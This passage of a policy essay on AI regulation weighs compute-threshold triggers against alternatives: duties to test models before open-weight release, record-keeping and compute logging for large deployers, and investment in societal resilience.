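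A rule-writer can keep the training trigger and adjust it, and California already has a procedure for this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Training compute does well on the first two criteria, because a developer chooses the size of a run before starting it and can estimate its total compute with a short formula. It currently does poorly on the third, because regulators depend on the developer's own figures.

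Adjusting the threshold is politically difficult. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models, while too narrow a definition misses dangerous ones. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a federal bill that Anthropic drafted with a threshold of 10²⁵, warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (his post is carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). His objection is strong if every model above the threshold brings heavy duties, but weaker if developers only have to test the model and show the results.

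A rule can separate those two steps, using compute to decide which models the government examines and expected harm to decide which ones it stops. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on what appears to be the same draft, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The duties described for California are only to publish and report, so a state that wants the power to stop a release has to add it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight on November 18.

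Rules can also use measures other than compute. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations, for models further trained to reason at length. This would catch the models that gain most from extra inference, but it would complicate the rule. Tests of what a model can do come closest to the actual concern, but a developer gets the results only after most of the training.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Loss is easier to apply to unusual hardware than a count of operations, because nobody has to decide what counts as a floating-point operation on a photonic chip. But as Kaplan points out, it leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming. A regulator would also need all companies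 to measure loss on the same text in order to compare them.

### Adding duties when developers release weights

A government could require a developer to run certain tests before publishing a model's weights, however much compute the developer used for training. The developer would have to test a version of the model with its refusals trained away and give it a large amount of inference compute, because users will try both. For hard-wired chips, the government could require the same tests before the developer sends the weights to the factory.

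The best argument for a duty at publication is its timing, because publication is the last moment when one party controls every copy of the model. The duty doesn't depend on predicting which hardware people will buy, and it would also cover capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

The duty would harm people who use open models for good purposes. Büchel and colleagues could study analog noise in Phi and Llama because Microsoft and Meta had published the weights, and outside safety researchers need the same access. A duty with no lower limit would also burden students who publish tiny models, so the rule still needs some measure of size or ability. A developer abroad may publish a model without any tests, and one download is enough for it to spread. The duty would be most effective for models whose developers have business to lose in the country that imposes it. It would not address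 theft, which calls for security requirements at the developer.

### Adding duties for large-scale deployment

Rules could require companies that run models for many users to keep records, report incidents and cut off abusers, even if those companies trained nothing. This responds to the objection about copies, because the requirements would apply to a cloud company that serves someone else's open-weight model from thousands of analog cards. No training rule covers such a company.

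Large companies could feasibly keep these records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing by purpose, in hours of chip time, to show how much goes into improving models and how much into serving customers. They argue that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Their scheme has to weight different chips against one another, so an analog or photonic chip would raise the scoring problems described for export rules. Counting the tokens a service generates, along with the size of the model, would avoid those problems for deployment.

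But the duty weakens as deployment spreads, because it needs an operator large enough to regulate. Ord expects distributed inference to make customer checks and data-center monitoring less effective. Extending the record requirement to everyone who owns a card would be intrusive and hard to enforce, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls. A deployment rule would therefore miss people running small models at home, but it could still cover the services that account for most use, as long as renting a model remains easier than running one yourself.

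### Investing in resilience

The remaining option is to make society harder to harm, whoever runs the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, which would leave time to prepare.

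The British cyber agency's findings support defensive measures for one kind of harm, cyberattacks. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. A patched server resists an attack equally well whether the attacker's model is open, stolen or hard-wired, and whether training it took 10²³ or 10²⁶ operations. No option other than defence works in all three of the cases above, or against models that already circulate.

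Resilience is slow and expensive to build, though, and hospitals, utilities and small firms pay for it instead of the developers. It also works best against frequent, familiar harms, where defenders can learn from each attack. A good defense against a weapon that could kill many people the first time someone used it might take years to build, so delaying the release of a model that makes such a weapon possible could be very valuable. Developers' tests would also help direct spending on resilience. If a company has to disclose before release that its model finds a new class of software flaw, defenders can start fixing those flaws before anyone puts the model on a card.
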